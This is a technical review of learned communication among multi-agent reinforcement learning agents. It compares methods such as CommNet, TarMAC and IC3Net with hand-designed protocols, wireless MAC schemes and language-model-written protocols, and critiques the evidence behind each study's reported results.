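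Averaging messages works for any number of agents in any order, so cars can enter and leave a junction during a run. But it loses information. In a group of 20 cars, each car receives every other car's message with a weight of 1/19, about 5%, however urgent the message is, and the average doesn't show who sent what. Sukhbaatar and colleagues found that most of the vectors their agents sent were close to zero. They suggest this may be because the agents share a channel, where messages are hard to follow if everyone sends them at once.

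The main test of CommNet was a simulated traffic junction. Each car follows a fixed route and can only advance or brake. It sees only the cells immediately around it but can communicate with all the other cars. A trial fails if any cars collide. With the best of three network types, the failure rate was 9.4% without communication, 8.4% with discrete symbols and 1.6% with CommNet. A single network with unrestricted connections between the cars failed in 4.8% of trials, so limiting communication to an average, as CommNet does, seems to have helped learning.

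The comparison with discrete symbols resembles the one between RIAL and DIAL, since the agents had to learn the symbols by trial and error. It is less controlled, though, because a vector of 50 numbers can also carry much more information than one symbol. CommNet's advantage nearly disappeared on a harder map with four connected junctions, where the failure rate was 26.9% without communication, 28.2% with symbols and 22.5% with CommNet. Separate training runs differed by about 6 points.

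The training schedule also helped the agents. Sukhbaatar and colleagues started with light traffic and gradually increased it, so the cars learned the basics before the junction became crowded.

In another test, five agents were drawn at random from a pool of 500, and each had to pull a different one of five levers, knowing only its own identity number. CommNet agents trained by reinforcement covered 94% of the levers, compared with 59% for agents without communication. This gap slightly overstates the benefit of communication, because agents pulling levers at random would cover about 67%.

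### How TarMAC directs a message

CommNet gives every agent almost the same mixture. The system in *TarMAC* lets each receiver have its own mixture, which depends on both the sender and the receiver. Targeting, or directing a message to some agents and not others, then works as follows:

1. Each sender $i$ broadcasts a message with two parts. The value $v_i$ is the content. The signature $k_i$ describes the agents for which the content is meant.
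2. Each receiver $j$ produces a query $q_j$ from its own hidden state, which stands for the kind of information it needs.
3. For every incoming message, the receiver multiplies the query and the signature entry by entry and adds up the products. It then divides by $\sqrt{d}$, where $d$ is the length of the two vectors, so that scores do not grow just because the vectors are long.
4. A softmax turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1:

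$$\alpha_{ji}=\frac{\exp\!\big(q_j\cdot k_i/\sqrt d\big)}{\sum_{l}\exp\!\big(q_j\cdot k_l/\sqrt d\big)}.$$

5. The receiver's input for its next decision is the weighted sum of the values:

$$c_j=\sum_i\alpha_{ji}\,v_i.$$

6. In versions with a second round, the agent first combines this input with its hidden state, $h'_j=\tanh\big(W[c_j\,\|\,h_j]\big)$, where $W$ contains learned weights and $\|$ means that one vector follows the other. It then produces a new signature, value and query from $h'_j$, and the agents go through the steps again before anyone acts.

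Suppose an agent is looking for something red. One teammate has found red in column 10 of a map, and another has found blue in column 30. The searcher's query is $(2,0)$, the first teammate's signature is $(2,0)$ and the second's is $(0,2)$. The two products are 4 and 0. Dividing by $\sqrt2$ gives 2.83 and 0, and the softmax gives

$$\frac{e^{2.83}}{e^{2.83}+e^{0}}\approx0.94\qquad\text{and}\qquad\frac{e^{0}}{e^{2.83}+e^{0}}\approx0.06.$$

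If the values are the column numbers, the searcher receives 0.94 × 10 + 0.06 × 30, or about 11. An agent looking for blue, with the query $(0,2)$, receives about 29 from the same two broadcasts. A plain average would give both agents 20, a column with neither red nor blue.

A sender can use its signature to change how much weight a receiver gives its message, but it can't block the message completely, because a softmax never gives a weight of exactly zero. For example, if the first teammate changed its signature to $(0,2)$, the searcher would give both messages a weight of 0.5, whatever its query. The real system also includes each agent's own message in the sum, so an agent that has already arrived can mostly attend to itself.

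### Addressing by property and by name

A TarMAC message has no field for the recipient's name. In the paper's example, a message may in effect be for "cars travelling on the west to east road", but the sender does not address it to a specific car, such as car 2.

Addressing by property suits teams whose members come and go. A car that turns onto the west-to-east road can produce a matching query at once, even if the sender has never encountered it, whereas a list of names would need an update. The sender only needs to know what kind of recipient its information would matter to, not who is on the road.

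The drawback is that agents with the same query receive the same weights, as the formula for $\alpha_{ji}$ shows. Suppose two cars approach a junction from the same road in equivalent situations, and exactly one of them should brake. A signature that describes their situation reaches both equally, so something else, such as a name, has to break the tie. The designers could supply names by giving each agent an identity number as an input, which the queries could then come to reflect. The distinction between the two kinds of addressing would then be less clear, since a name is also a property, one that only a single agent has.

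### What targeting added to the scores

*TarMAC* compares three conditions on several tasks: no messages, messages without attention, and the full system. The table gives the percentage of successful trials. In the traffic task, CommNet serves as the condition with messages but no attention.

| Task | No messages | Averaged messages | TarMAC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard traffic junction, up to 20 cars | 74.1 | 78.9 | 84.6 with one round, 97.1 with two |
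| SHAPES, four agents with the same goal | 83.6 | 89.5 | 89.5 |
| SHAPES, four agents with different goals | 69.1 | 82.4 | 85.8 |
| House3D, four agents looking for a fireplace | 62.1 | 64.3 | 68.9 |

SHAPES is a flat world of coloured shapes, where each agent sees a small patch and has to reach a shape of a given colour. Attention didn't help when all four agents were looking for red, as one would expect, since an agent that finds red has information all the others can use. When the goals were red, red, green and blue, attention raised the success rate by 3.4 points. This fits the idea that targeting messages helps when agents need different information, but the evidence is weak because the two rates have standard errors of 2.1 and 2.5 points over five training runs.

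In House3D, a set of simulated homes that the agents see in first person, attention added 4.6 points. The agents needed 186.5 steps on average without messages, 101.3 with averaged messages and 82.5 with attention, so most of the saving in steps came from communicating at all.

TarMAC's largest gain over CommNet, which averages messages, was on the hard traffic junction. With one round of communication, TarMAC succeeded in 84.6% of trials, 5.7 points more than CommNet, with standard errors above 3 points for both. Most of the gain came with a second round, which raised TarMAC's success rate to 97.1%. The experiment had no two-round version without attention, so it can't separate the benefit of directing messages from the benefit of exchanging them twice. On an easier junction, both methods succeeded in more than 99% of trials.

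The amount of content a message could carry mattered less. On the hard junction, a one-number value did almost as well as a 64-number value.

### How much of the targeting came from the reward

*TarMAC* says that the agents learned their targeting "purely from task rewards with no hand-coding". The evidence it gives there is a rank correlation of 0.49 between the number of cars on the road and the number of cars that others attend to (those given a weight above 0.1). A rank correlation is 1 if two quantities always rise together and 0 if they are unrelated. The correlation rises to 0.53 if one allows three time steps for the cars to adjust.

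This is poor evidence of targeting, because the two numbers could rise together even if the cars spread their attention evenly over all the cars present. With five cars, each would get a weight of 0.2, and with eight, 0.125, so all of them would count. The match would be perfect up to nine cars. With ten or more, every weight would be 0.1 or less and the count would drop to zero, so the measure also behaves oddly in heavy traffic. The correlation of 0.49 shows that attention varied with the size of the team, as the paper concludes, but it doesn't show that the cars picked out the right messages.

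Other observations are more convincing. Cars received the most attention between the first and second junctions on their route, where their position matters most to others. In one SHAPES run, an agent looking for blue began attending to a teammate as the teammate passed blue, and later reached blue itself. These observations show which agents received high attention weights, but only a test that changes the messages could establish whether the messages affected what the receivers did.

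The other half of the claim is "no hand-coding". The designers did not tell any agent whom to address and gave no feedback on the attention weights, but they supplied at least four things that made targeting much easier to learn.

- **Attention.** Signatures, queries and the rule for matching them were there before training began. The agents had to learn what to put into them. They did not have to discover that messages can have addresses.
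- **A differentiable channel.** If a receiver gave too much weight to a useless message, its error went back to the sender's signature as well as to its own query.
- **Shared parameters.** Every agent produced signatures and queries in the same way.
- **A centralised critic.** The critic saw the hidden states and actions of all the agents, which made the learning signal considerably less noisy.

The paper credits attention with an "inductive bias", a built-in lean towards certain solutions. It tests versions without messages or attention, but none without the shared parameters or the critic, so how much those two contribute is unknown. The agents learned from reward alone in the loose sense that the task score was their only feedback. In House3D, the score included rewards for moving towards the target, but none for the messages.

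The relabelling argument for the guide and driver's symbols applies to addresses too. Rotate every query and every signature by the same angle, and the products between them stay the same:

$$(Rq)\cdot(Rk)=q\cdot k.$$

In the example above, "looking for red" could just as well be $(0,2)$ or $(1.41,1.41)$, as long as the signatures were rotated in the same way. The weights, the actions and the reward would not change. The reward can therefore favour signatures and queries that match, but it can't determine which numbers stand for which property. This causes no trouble in a team that shares one network, because all the agents have the same arbitrary code from the first step of training and don't have to find a convention by luck, as the guide and the driver did.

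### Learning when to speak

TarMAC agents always send something. Singh, Jain and Sukhbaatar (2018), in *Learning when to Communicate at Scale in Multiagent Cooperative and Competitive Tasks*, let agents choose silence. Their system, IC3Net, adds a gate $g_{j'}$ to CommNet's average, which is 1 if agent $j'$ speaks and 0 if it doesn't:

$$c_j=\frac{1}{J-1}\,C\sum_{j'\neq j}g_{j'}\,h_{j'},$$

where $C$ is a learned matrix. The content of the messages still learns from the receivers' errors. A yes-or-no choice has no gradient, so the gate learns by trial and error with REINFORCE. Each agent also gets its own reward in place of a team average, so it can learn that speaking helps others at its own expense.

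Singh and colleagues tested the gate on predators that search a grid for a stationary prey. A predator loses 0.05 per step until it reaches the prey, then earns a reward on every step. As more predators arrive, this reward grows in the cooperative version, shrinks in the competitive version, and stays the same in the mixed version. The prey also has a gate and earns 0.05 for each step before a predator finds it.

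The agents learned to use their gates in line with these incentives, without being told when silence would help them. Cooperating predators spoke almost all the time. Competing predators spoke rarely, and mostly before they reached the prey, when exchanging information could still speed up their own search. The prey learned to keep silent in every version, though this took longer when the predators cooperated.

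At the traffic junction, IC3Net succeeded in 72.4% of trials on the hard map and CommNet in 50.2%. Singh and colleagues fixed the gate at 1 for this test because they had found that cooperating agents almost always need to communicate. IC3Net's advantage must therefore come from the individual rewards or other differences in the set-up, not from the gate. The rates are not comparable with TarMAC's, because the cars in this test could see only their own location.

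The gate was active in the mixed predator task. On the largest grid, with ten predators, IC3Net needed 52.4 steps on average, against 76.5 for CommNet and 75.0 for agents with individual rewards and no messages. *TarMAC* reports that replacing IC3Net's message averaging with attention lowered the figure to 41.7, and to 35.6 with two rounds of communication. Agents in the combined system decide both whether to send a message and whom to target. The gate matters in competition because attention alone always passes a little of each message to every agent.

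*When to Communicate* (Kaman, 2026) did not reproduce the figure of 52.4 steps. Kaman ran IC3Net five times on the same task and got about 75 steps, roughly what Singh and colleagues reported for agents that don't communicate. Kaman attributes the difference to tuning that the original paper did not report. Singh and colleagues do mention that they tuned the learning rate, whereas Kaman kept it fixed, so the gate may work only within a narrow range of settings. Kaman also found that the agents' rate of communication fluctuated throughout training.

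Kaman's remedy is to take the decision away from the reward. Each agent keeps a "belief", a set of eight probabilities computed from its hidden state, and agent $i$ communicates with agent $j$ only if their last beliefs differ by more than a fixed amount:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(b^i_{t-1}\,\|\,b^j_{t-1}\big)>\varepsilon .$$

$D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. With $\varepsilon=0.5$, the success rate on the large grid rose from 31% to 42%, and the average number of steps fell from 75.3 to 73.8. On a smaller grid, the learned gate needed fewer steps than the fixed rule at every threshold Kaman tried. The rule also requires hidden communication, because someone has to compare the two beliefs even when the gate stays shut.

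### What newer designs add

Three systems from 2025 and 2026 add more structure to communication. *Learning Communication Skills in Multi-task Multi-agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Zhu, Dastani and Wang, 2026) trains one set of agents on several tasks at once, with a single shared message format. *HiComm* (Zhao, Jha and colleagues, 2026) lets receivers request specific information. MARC, from *Robust and Efficient Communication for Multi-Agent Learning* (Pina, De Silva and Artaud, 2026), trains messages to help predict what the agents will see next. The table compares these systems with the earlier ones.

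| System | Who receives a message | How the messages learn | Feedback besides the task reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| RIAL | fixed by the task | trial and error | none |
| DIAL | fixed by the task | receiver's error | none |
| CommNet | everyone, averaged | receivers' errors | none |
| IC3Net | everyone, if the sender's gate is open | receivers' errors, with trial and error for the gate | none |
| TarMAC | everyone, with learned weights | receivers' errors | none |
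| Multi-task communication skills | agents whose link to the sender exceeds a preset strength | receivers' errors | how well messages predict the sender's action |
| HiComm | the agent that asked | receiver's error | whether the choices lead to information the receiver lacks |
| MARC | everyone, with learned weights | receivers' errors | how well messages predict the next observation |

Because of the feedback in the last column, the last three do not count as reward-only training.

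In Zhu and colleagues' system, an encoder turns observations from any of the tasks into a message of fixed length. The system then gives each link between two agents a learned score and drops links that score below a threshold chosen by the designers, usually 0.5. During training, another network predicts the sender's action from its message, and the prediction errors also shape the message. Removing both the threshold and the predictor lowered the average win rate in all five groups of tasks. In an earlier version of the work, Zhu, Dastani and Wang (2025) found that combining a high threshold with a heavy weight on prediction could make performance collapse.

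The complete system had the highest average win rate in three of the five groups. In the other two, a method without messages matched it by the end of training, so good scores on those tasks don't show that communication is necessary.

HiComm places the tightest limits on what a message can be. It suits tasks whose observations are already grouped, such as computers within the parts of an office network. The receiver first picks a group, then a teammate to ask about it. The teammate picks one item in that group and sends back its own record of the item unchanged. The receiver addresses the group by property and the teammate by name, since the network scores each possible sender separately. An additional loss steers all three choices towards records that add to what the receiver already has.

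This largely removes the problem of arbitrary codes, because the message consists of an address and an entry from the sender's observation, and the designers know what both mean. The agents still have to learn which question to ask and how to use the answer.

Zhao and colleagues tested HiComm on a simulated cyber-attack, a StarCraft battle game and a football game. In the cyber task with a centralised critic, the attackers scored 990 without messages and 2,110 when every agent received all its teammates' observations. HiComm scored 1,941 with 7.7 kilobytes of messages per receiver per episode. The better of two systems with free-form learned messages scored 1,692 with 36.8 kilobytes. HiComm had the higher reward in nine of ten comparisons and always sent the least data. The exception was the cyber task without a centralised critic, where a system with free-form messages scored 1,623 to HiComm's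 1,527 but sent about 17 times as much data.

MARC uses attention much as TarMAC does and adds a network that predicts each agent's next observation from earlier observations and messages. Pina and colleagues justify this with a theorem that knowing the messages cannot make the next observation more uncertain. The theorem is correct, but it also holds for useless messages, so only the experiments support adding the prediction loss.

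Those experiments also retested the older systems. In one task, four agents had to catch two moving prey. Each catch required at least two agents, and the team was penalized whenever an agent tried alone. With a mild penalty, TarMAC scored above zero. With heavier penalties, MARC and the much simpler CommNet scored above zero, but TarMAC did not. Pina and colleagues trained TarMAC with QMIX, which splits one team value among the agents, instead of the original actor-critic method, so its failure may have as much to do with the learning algorithm as with targeting. CommNet did badly in one of the StarCraft battles, and Pina and colleagues describe both older systems as inconsistent from task to task.

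## Comparisons with signalling designed by hand

Most training experiments compare learned messages with silence or with other learned messages. A team that outperforms its silent counterpart has benefited from communicating, but it may still do much worse than it would have with a simple code written by an engineer. Measuring that gap requires testing a designed protocol on the same task. Designed protocols also have advantages that a task score doesn't measure.

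### What a message standard fixes in advance

The Foundation for Intelligent Physical Agents, an association of companies and universities, wrote standards so that agents from different developers could work together. FIPA (2002) lists thirteen fields that a message in its agent communication language may contain. If the guide and the driver used this language, the main fields of a message might look like this:

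| Field | Purpose | Example |
|---|---|---|
| performative | the kind of act, such as informing or requesting | inform |
| sender | the agent that sends the message | guide |
| receiver | one agent or a set of agents, by name | driver |
| content | the information itself | goal in north |
| ontology | the list of terms that gives the content its meaning | sector map |
| conversation-id | a label that replies repeat | guide-17 |

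In a hand-designed language, agents don't have to discover that "inform" introduces a fact or that "driver" is an address, because the design specifies both. Targeting is also defined exactly. If an "inform" message names three receivers, the sender intends each of them to believe the content. An agent that can't process a field can reply that it has not understood, but a learned driver turns any symbol into some action, whether or not its training prepared it for that symbol.

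Designers can also test agents against the written rules. A program can check a log of messages to confirm that each one has a performative, the only compulsory field, and that replies repeat the label of their conversation. Checking that agents respect the meaning of the messages is harder, because the standard describes that meaning partly in terms of what the sender intends others to believe, and it is unclear how to find such an intention in a program. Labrou, Finin and Peng, who discuss FIPA's language alongside its rival KQML, complained that the debate about semantics had drawn attention away from practical problems.

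The main benefit of a public language is that strangers can use it, but the standard only has a field for the ontology and does not supply the vocabulary for any particular task. Agents may also fail to understand each other if their developers leave out fields that seem obvious from context. FIPA warns that using the language without a fixed pattern of conversation is "an extremely ambitious undertaking".

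Somebody has to write the rules of a designed protocol and persuade other developers to adopt them. Zhang, Zhong and Yu (2026), in *Learning Multi-Agent Communication Protocol*, add that rigid protocols adapt poorly to changing environments. Many systems also never interact with another developer's agents. Poslad, in *Specifying Protocols for Multi-Agent Systems Interaction*, notes that most agent models proposed since the mid-1980s led to systems in which all the agents came from one developer. For such a developer, the choice between a designed code and a learned one depends largely on how well the agents perform.

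### An unequal comparison

*Communicating Plans, Not Percepts* (Hill, Koh and Jishnuanandh, 2025) compares learned messages with an "engineered" protocol. Two agents on a grid had to end up on two different goals, and each could see only what was within two cells of it. On a 10 × 10 grid, agents that learned their messages from scratch succeeded in 30.8% of trials, and agents with the engineered protocol in 99.9%. On a 15 × 15 grid, the figures were 12.2% and 96.5%.

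However, the teams differed in much more than the origin of their code. The first team could send one bit per step, while the second team's messages had eight parts with eight possible symbols each, or 24 bits in total. (Chauhan and Bera, whose comparison follows, describe these messages as continuous, but the settings in Hill and colleagues' appendix show that they were discrete.) The second team also had a module that simulated the agent's next three moves and a network that condensed them into a message. Its designers decided that messages should be about plans, but the agents learned from the reward which symbols to send for which plan.

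Extra capacity alone would probably not have helped the first team. When Hill and colleagues gave it a wider channel, training stopped working. Only versions with a single symbol of two or three possible values reliably got above a 1% success rate. But the networks also differed, so the experiment can't show how much the message design contributed.

The silent team's score of 0% on both grids is also suspicious. Two agents that can't communicate can still search for the goals, so the score probably reflects failed training rather than the best a silent team could do.

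### Two bits for each sender

*Emergence, Not Bandwidth* (Chauhan and Bera, 2026) compares a designed sender with a learned one, each sending exactly 2 bits at every decision. In each of the three simulated robot tasks, one agent sees a hidden variable with four possible values, and the other needs to act on it. The designed sender follows a fixed table with one symbol for each value. The learned sender also has four symbols but must work out how to use them, with the receiver's errors passed back to it as in DIAL. The receiver learns from the reward in both teams, so even the designed team has only the sender's half of its protocol fixed by hand.

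The tasks differ in how strongly the robots affect each other physically. In the uncoupled task, an aerial observer sees which of four sectors holds a goal, and a ground vehicle must drive there, much like the guide and the driver. In the partly coupled task, two robot arms carry a bar to a target that only one of them can see. Chauhan and Bera also removed the bar and the partner's hand from the other arm's observations, so that it couldn't just follow its partner's movements. In the rigidly coupled task, two humanoids carry a box by fixed handles.

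The table gives the average success rate over 25 training runs. The last column is for a sender without the 2-bit limit.

| Task | Silence | Learned sender | Designed sender | No limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Observer and vehicle (uncoupled) | 0.000 | 0.983 | 0.999 | 1.000 |
| Two arms (partly coupled) | 0.494 | 0.562 | 0.936 | 0.984 |
| Two humanoids (rigidly coupled) | 0.999 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

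The humanoids don't need messages. According to Chauhan and Bera, each one can sense through the handles where the other is going.

In the vehicle task, a learned code works almost as well as one designed by hand. Comparing it with no signalling exaggerates its benefit, because the vehicle trained without messages learned to stand still. A fairer baseline is a scripted vehicle that always drives to one sector without receiving a message, which finds the goal in 24.2% of trials.

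In the two-arm task, the designed sender beat the learned one by 0.374, with a 95% interval of ±0.125. The learned sender beat silence by only 0.068 ± 0.163, so it may not have helped at all. The runs fell into two clusters, one of successes and one of failures, so these averages are somewhat misleading. The middle half of the runs averaged 1.000 with the designed sender, 0.482 with the learned one and 0.368 with silence. Since the designed sender succeeded with 2 bits, a lack of capacity can't explain the learned sender's failure.

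Chauhan and Bera also conclude that physical coupling determines how useful messages are. Their evidence is weaker, because the three tasks involve different robots and different goals. They could have isolated the effect by running the two-arm task with the second arm's view restored, but they list that comparison as unmeasured.

To check whether their learning method was at fault, they tried two others that had done slightly better in the vehicle task. RIAL, in which the sender learns by trial and error, reached 0.691 with the two arms. It beat silence by 0.196, a little under half of the designed sender's advantage. This is surprising because DIAL usually did better in Foerster and colleagues' experiments, though both figures here are quite uncertain. The other method, a variant of DIAL that turns numbers into symbols differently, reached 0.486, no better than silence. Adding a centralised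 critic to the original method didn't help either, with the learned sender averaging 0.531 over 11 runs.

### Why neither agent starts

Two agents must change together to learn a code. The guide can't raise the score while the driver ignores its symbols, and the driver can't raise it while the symbols don't depend on the sector. Eccles, Bachrach and colleagues (2019), in *Biases for Emergent Communication in Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning*, call this a joint exploration problem.

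Any accidental link between sectors and symbols gives the other agent something to learn from. The urn learners with two equally likely states escape the deadlock in this way. But as Eccles and colleagues point out, weak signals may not be enough to break it if the receiver has a single best action without them.

Suppose the goal is in the north 70% of the time and in each of the other three sectors 10% of the time. A driver that always goes north scores 0.7. If the guide starts sending A whenever the goal is in the east, but still chooses at random among the four symbols otherwise, the driver receives A with the goal in the east on 10% of all trials and with the goal in the north on 17.5% (0.7 × 0.25). The driver's best response to A is therefore still to go north, so the guide gains nothing from the change. Designers often reward agents for random behaviour to keep them exploring, but this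 makes the problem worse by pushing the guide's symbols back towards chance.

This may partly explain why the two arms did so much worse than the vehicle. Without messages, the arms succeed about half the time and the vehicle never does, so only the receiving arm can do worse by acting on unreliable messages.

Hill and colleagues also tried a version of their task in which each agent could see only its partner's goal, so the agents had to exchange information. The team with one-bit messages still failed to learn.

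### Pushing each agent to go first

Eccles and colleagues' remedy is to give each agent a reason to start before the other does. They train each agent with an added loss, a penalty that training is meant to minimize.

The speaker's loss encourages positive signalling, which means sending different messages in different situations:

$$L_{\text{signal}}=-\lambda\,H(\bar\pi_M)+\big(H(m\mid x)-H_{\text{target}}\big)^2 .$$

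$H$ is entropy, a measure of randomness, $\bar\pi_M$ is the speaker's average use of its symbols, $x$ is what it has observed and done, and $\lambda$ is a weight. The first term favours using all the symbols equally often overall. The second limits how random the choice is in any one situation. The target entropy is typically half the maximum, so with four symbols it would be 1 bit, as random as a coin toss between two of them. Aiming for zero entropy led to poor solutions. Eccles and colleagues suspect this is because the gradients become infinite and no gradual path connects some codes with others.

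The listener's loss encourages positive listening, which means acting differently on different messages:

$$L_{\text{listen}}=-\sum_a\big|\pi_A(a\mid x)-\bar\pi_A(a\mid x')\big| .$$

Here $x'$ is the listener's history with the messages removed, and $\bar\pi_A$ is a prediction of what the listener would do without them. The more the messages change the listener's behaviour, the lower the loss.

Neither loss favours a useful code. A speaker could satisfy the first by reporting something irrelevant, and most ways of reacting to messages make a team perform worse. The losses are meant to get the agents using the channel, after which the task reward can improve the code. They still give feedback on the messages, so the agents are no longer trained on reward alone.

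Eccles and colleagues tested them on two tasks. In the first, a speaker and a listener each saw a different handwritten digit, the speaker could send one of 20 symbols, and the listener had to name the sum of the digits. In the second, Treasure Hunt, one agent could easily find treasure at the bottom of one of four tunnels but could not reach it, while the other could reach it but had to search. The table gives the percentage of 50 runs that scored clearly above the maximum possible without messages in the first task, or above what teams without messages had achieved in Treasure Hunt.

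| Added losses | Digit sums | Treasure Hunt |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 28 |
| Listening | 88 | 64 |
| Signalling | 98 | 84 |
| Both | 100 | 94 |

In the digit task, Eccles and colleagues also tracked how much each agent could gain from the channel throughout training. The speaker's potential gain rose before the listener's with the listening loss, and after it with the signalling loss. This is good evidence for their explanation because it shows that each loss creates an incentive for the other agent.

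Rewarding the speaker for influencing the listener did not help, and none of the 50 runs on the digit task succeeded. A speaker can influence a listener even when its messages don't depend on what the speaker sees. Hill and colleagues got a similar result with a bonus for messages that changed the receiver's estimate of how well it would do. A large bonus disrupted the main task, and a small one had no effect.

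The Treasure Hunt codes were often incomplete even with both losses. In a typical run, the finder reported only on the rightmost tunnel and left the collector to search the others. The collector acted on these reports. When Eccles and colleagues replaced the messages with constant repetition of the symbol for that tunnel, the collector reached the tunnel in 36 steps on average, compared with 101 normally.

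*Inductive Bias for Emergent Communication in a Continuous Setting* (2023) extends the signalling loss to messages made of real numbers. Chauhan and Bera included Eccles and colleagues' losses among their comparison methods, but reported results for them only on the vehicle task, where the losses weren't needed and the team scored 0.931. The two-arm task would have been a much more informative test.

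### A new sender for a trained receiver

Chauhan and Bera tested the joint exploration account in another way. They trained a two-arm team with the designed sender, copied its networks into a new team, and let the new team learn its own messages. The new sender started with no code, but its partner already reacted to four symbols. The success rate rose from 0.562 to 0.857. Of the 25 runs, 16 did better than the matching run from scratch, 7 equally well and 2 worse. The designed sender remained ahead by 0.079 ± 0.092, a difference that could be due to chance.

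They argue by elimination that the original problem was finding a code when the sender and the receiver both start from nothing. If four learned symbols couldn't express a useful code, the new team would have failed too. If agents found good codes but then lost them, the new team's success would not have lasted through training.

The main weakness is that the new team inherited not only a receiver that responds to messages but also arms trained to carry the bar and a trained critic. It also learned for 15 million steps beyond the 15 million that produced the copied networks. Chauhan and Bera accept that these advantages inflate the improvement of 0.295, but hold that the elimination argument still holds, which is true only if the new team succeeded because of its messages. They don't report a silent team with the same head start, which would have shown how much the inherited skills contributed.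 Discovery is still the most plausible explanation, though how much of the gap it explains is uncertain. Agents learned a good code over the same kind of channel in the vehicle task, and Eccles and colleagues found the same obstacle in very different tasks.

All the runs also used one family of learning algorithms, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), and stopped at 15 million steps. Some of the failed two-arm runs might have succeeded with more training. Chauhan and Bera mention that their learned channels effectively used one symbol for roughly the first 2 million steps, and that a channel that looked like a failure at 0.38 reached 0.98 by 13 million.

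### What the best message contains

The designed sender is a fair yardstick only if naming the hidden value is a sensible use of 2 bits. Chauhan and Bera back this up with a theorem about the best possible message on a limited channel. Such a message depends only on what matters to the receiver's decision, and not on everything the sender has seen:

$$I(H;M\mid\Psi,U)=0 .$$

$H$ is the sender's history, $M$ the message, and $U$ any randomness the agents share. $\Psi$ summarises what in the history is relevant to the receiver's beliefs and to the differences in value between the receiver's actions. The equation means that, given $\Psi$ and $U$, the message contains no further information about $H$.

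The proof is by contradiction. Suppose the best message contained information beyond $\Psi$. The sender could replace it with a message drawn at random from those it would use in situations with the same $\Psi$. The receiver would do just as well, but the new message would use less of the channel's capacity, so the original wasn't the best.

For example, suppose the guide sees the goal's sector and colour, each with four possible values, and can send 2 bits. A code that names the sector scores 1. A code that uses one bit for the sector and one for the colour conveys as much of what the guide saw, but it leaves the driver with two possible sectors and scores 1/2. In a small problem that Chauhan and Bera could solve exactly, the best code for reconstructing the state lost 47% of the possible gain from communication, though that figure applies only to their example.

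They also prove a bound on the loss from compressing messages over a long task. The bound grows in proportion to the number of steps if errors in the agents' beliefs fade with time, and with the square of that number in the worst case.

The codes learned in the vehicle task fit the first theorem reasonably well. Knowing the symbol raised the accuracy of guessing the sector by 17.6 percentage points over always guessing the most common one, and the accuracy of guessing which way the vehicle had to steer by 16.7 points. The symbols served partly as place names and partly as steering instructions.

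### Codes that only one partner can use

Chauhan and Bera then exchanged partners among the 25 teams from the vehicle task. Success fell from 0.980 in self-play to 0.144 in cross-play, averaged over all 600 pairings. The scripted vehicle that receives no messages scored 0.242, so messages from an unfamiliar partner were worse than none. The designed senders all follow the same table, so exchanging them would not change the code.

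The best single translation table recovered only 17.3% of the lost score. A table would have recovered all of it if the learned codes had differed only in their labels, as in the relabelling argument. Chauhan and Bera had reason to expect more, because they also prove that, under certain conditions, all optimal codes are relabellings of one another. The relabelling may vary with the context, so they also tried a separate table for each of four contexts. This recovered 14.7% of the loss, while a scrambled control recovered 8.6%. They estimate that at least 77% of the loss remains after the best translation they could construct.

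This doesn't refute the theorem, which concerns optimal codes, whereas these codes came from imperfect learners. The test was also poor, as Chauhan and Bera admit. Most trials ended before reaching the later contexts, so one of the four tables rested on about nine time steps and another on about two. But an engineer who wants to combine agents from separate runs faces a harder problem than relabelling. Matching up the symbols is not enough, because the agents also divide up the situations differently.

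### Wireless networks, where learned signals did better

Learned signalling has beaten a designed protocol in one engineering problem. Transmissions from phones that share a radio channel can collide if sent at the same time, so the phones need rules for when each may transmit, known as a medium access control (MAC) protocol. In *The Emergence of Wireless MAC Protocols with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Mota, Valcarce and colleagues (2021) trained a simulated base station and two phones to develop their own protocol.

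Their designed baseline works as follows:

1. A phone with data to send transmits a request.
2. The base station picks one of the requesting phones at random and sends it a grant.
3. That phone transmits its data.
4. The base station sends an acknowledgement, and the phone deletes the data from its memory.

The learning agents had two possible messages from phone to station and three from station to phone, with no agreed meanings. This is no more than the designed protocol needs, if sending nothing counts as a message. The reward was +3 when new data arrived, −3 when a phone deleted data that had not arrived, and −1 at every other step.

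The learned protocol delivered more data per unit of time than the designed one because it finished the job sooner. This held at error rates from one failed transmission in ten to one in ten thousand. It was slightly less reliable, losing 0.027% of the data on the final test compared with 0.002% for the designed protocol, a difference that could matter for some uses.

Several things favoured the learned protocol. Each phone had only one or two packets to send, so requests and grants took up a large part of the total time. A general-purpose protocol cannot exploit this, although an engineer who knew it in advance might also have found a quicker scheme. Mota and colleagues also used a centralised critic during training, and without it the learned protocol no longer beat the baseline when each phone had two packets. They also trained 32 protocols and kept the best. This is reasonable for an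 engineer, who needs only one that works, but it doesn't show how often the reward leads to a good protocol, which Chauhan and Bera's averages measure.

Keshtiarast, Renaldi and Petrova (2024), in *Wireless MAC Protocol Synthesis and Optimization with Multi-Agent Distributed Reinforcement Learning*, later trained agents on local observations in the network simulator ns-3. They too report better performance than existing protocols across a range of simulated conditions. But both studies trained all the devices together, so a phone from another manufacturer would have to learn their code before it could join, whereas it could follow a published standard from the start.

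### Protocols written by a language model

A language model can now do some of the designer's work. In *LLM-Guided Communication for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Bae, Park and colleagues (2026) give a model a description of the task and of each number the agents observe. The model writes the protocol as a short Python program with no trainable parts, and the agents then learn to act on the messages. Like an engineer's table, the protocol is readable and is fixed before the agents start training.

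In one StarCraft task, ten units called Banelings must attack an enemy that only an eleventh unit, the Overseer, can see. The first version of the program sends each Baneling 14 numbers: the enemy's horizontal and vertical distance from the Overseer, whether it is visible, and an 11-number code that identifies the sender. Anyone who reads the program can see who sends, who receives and what each number means.

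The system then improves the protocol in two rounds. In each round, a separate network tries to reconstruct the full state of the game from each agent's observations and messages. The language model receives a report of what the network could not recover and adds information to fill the gaps. In the StarCraft task, the first report showed that the Banelings could not tell where the Overseer was, so the model added its position and recent history. The second showed that some Banelings still knew less than others, so the model added a common reference point and the identities of the units each agent could see. Across Bae and colleagues' communication-heavy StarCraft tasks, the average win rate rose from 68.5% with the first version of the protocol to 77.8% after the first revision and 82.9% after the second.

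They also compared the system with learned messages in battles where the units and their positions changed every time. In one of the three settings, the system won 67.9% of battles, compared with 63.8% for the best method with learned messages and 61.7% for a team without messages. TarMAC, which also learns its messages, won only 29.7%, so learned messages can make a team perform much worse than having none.

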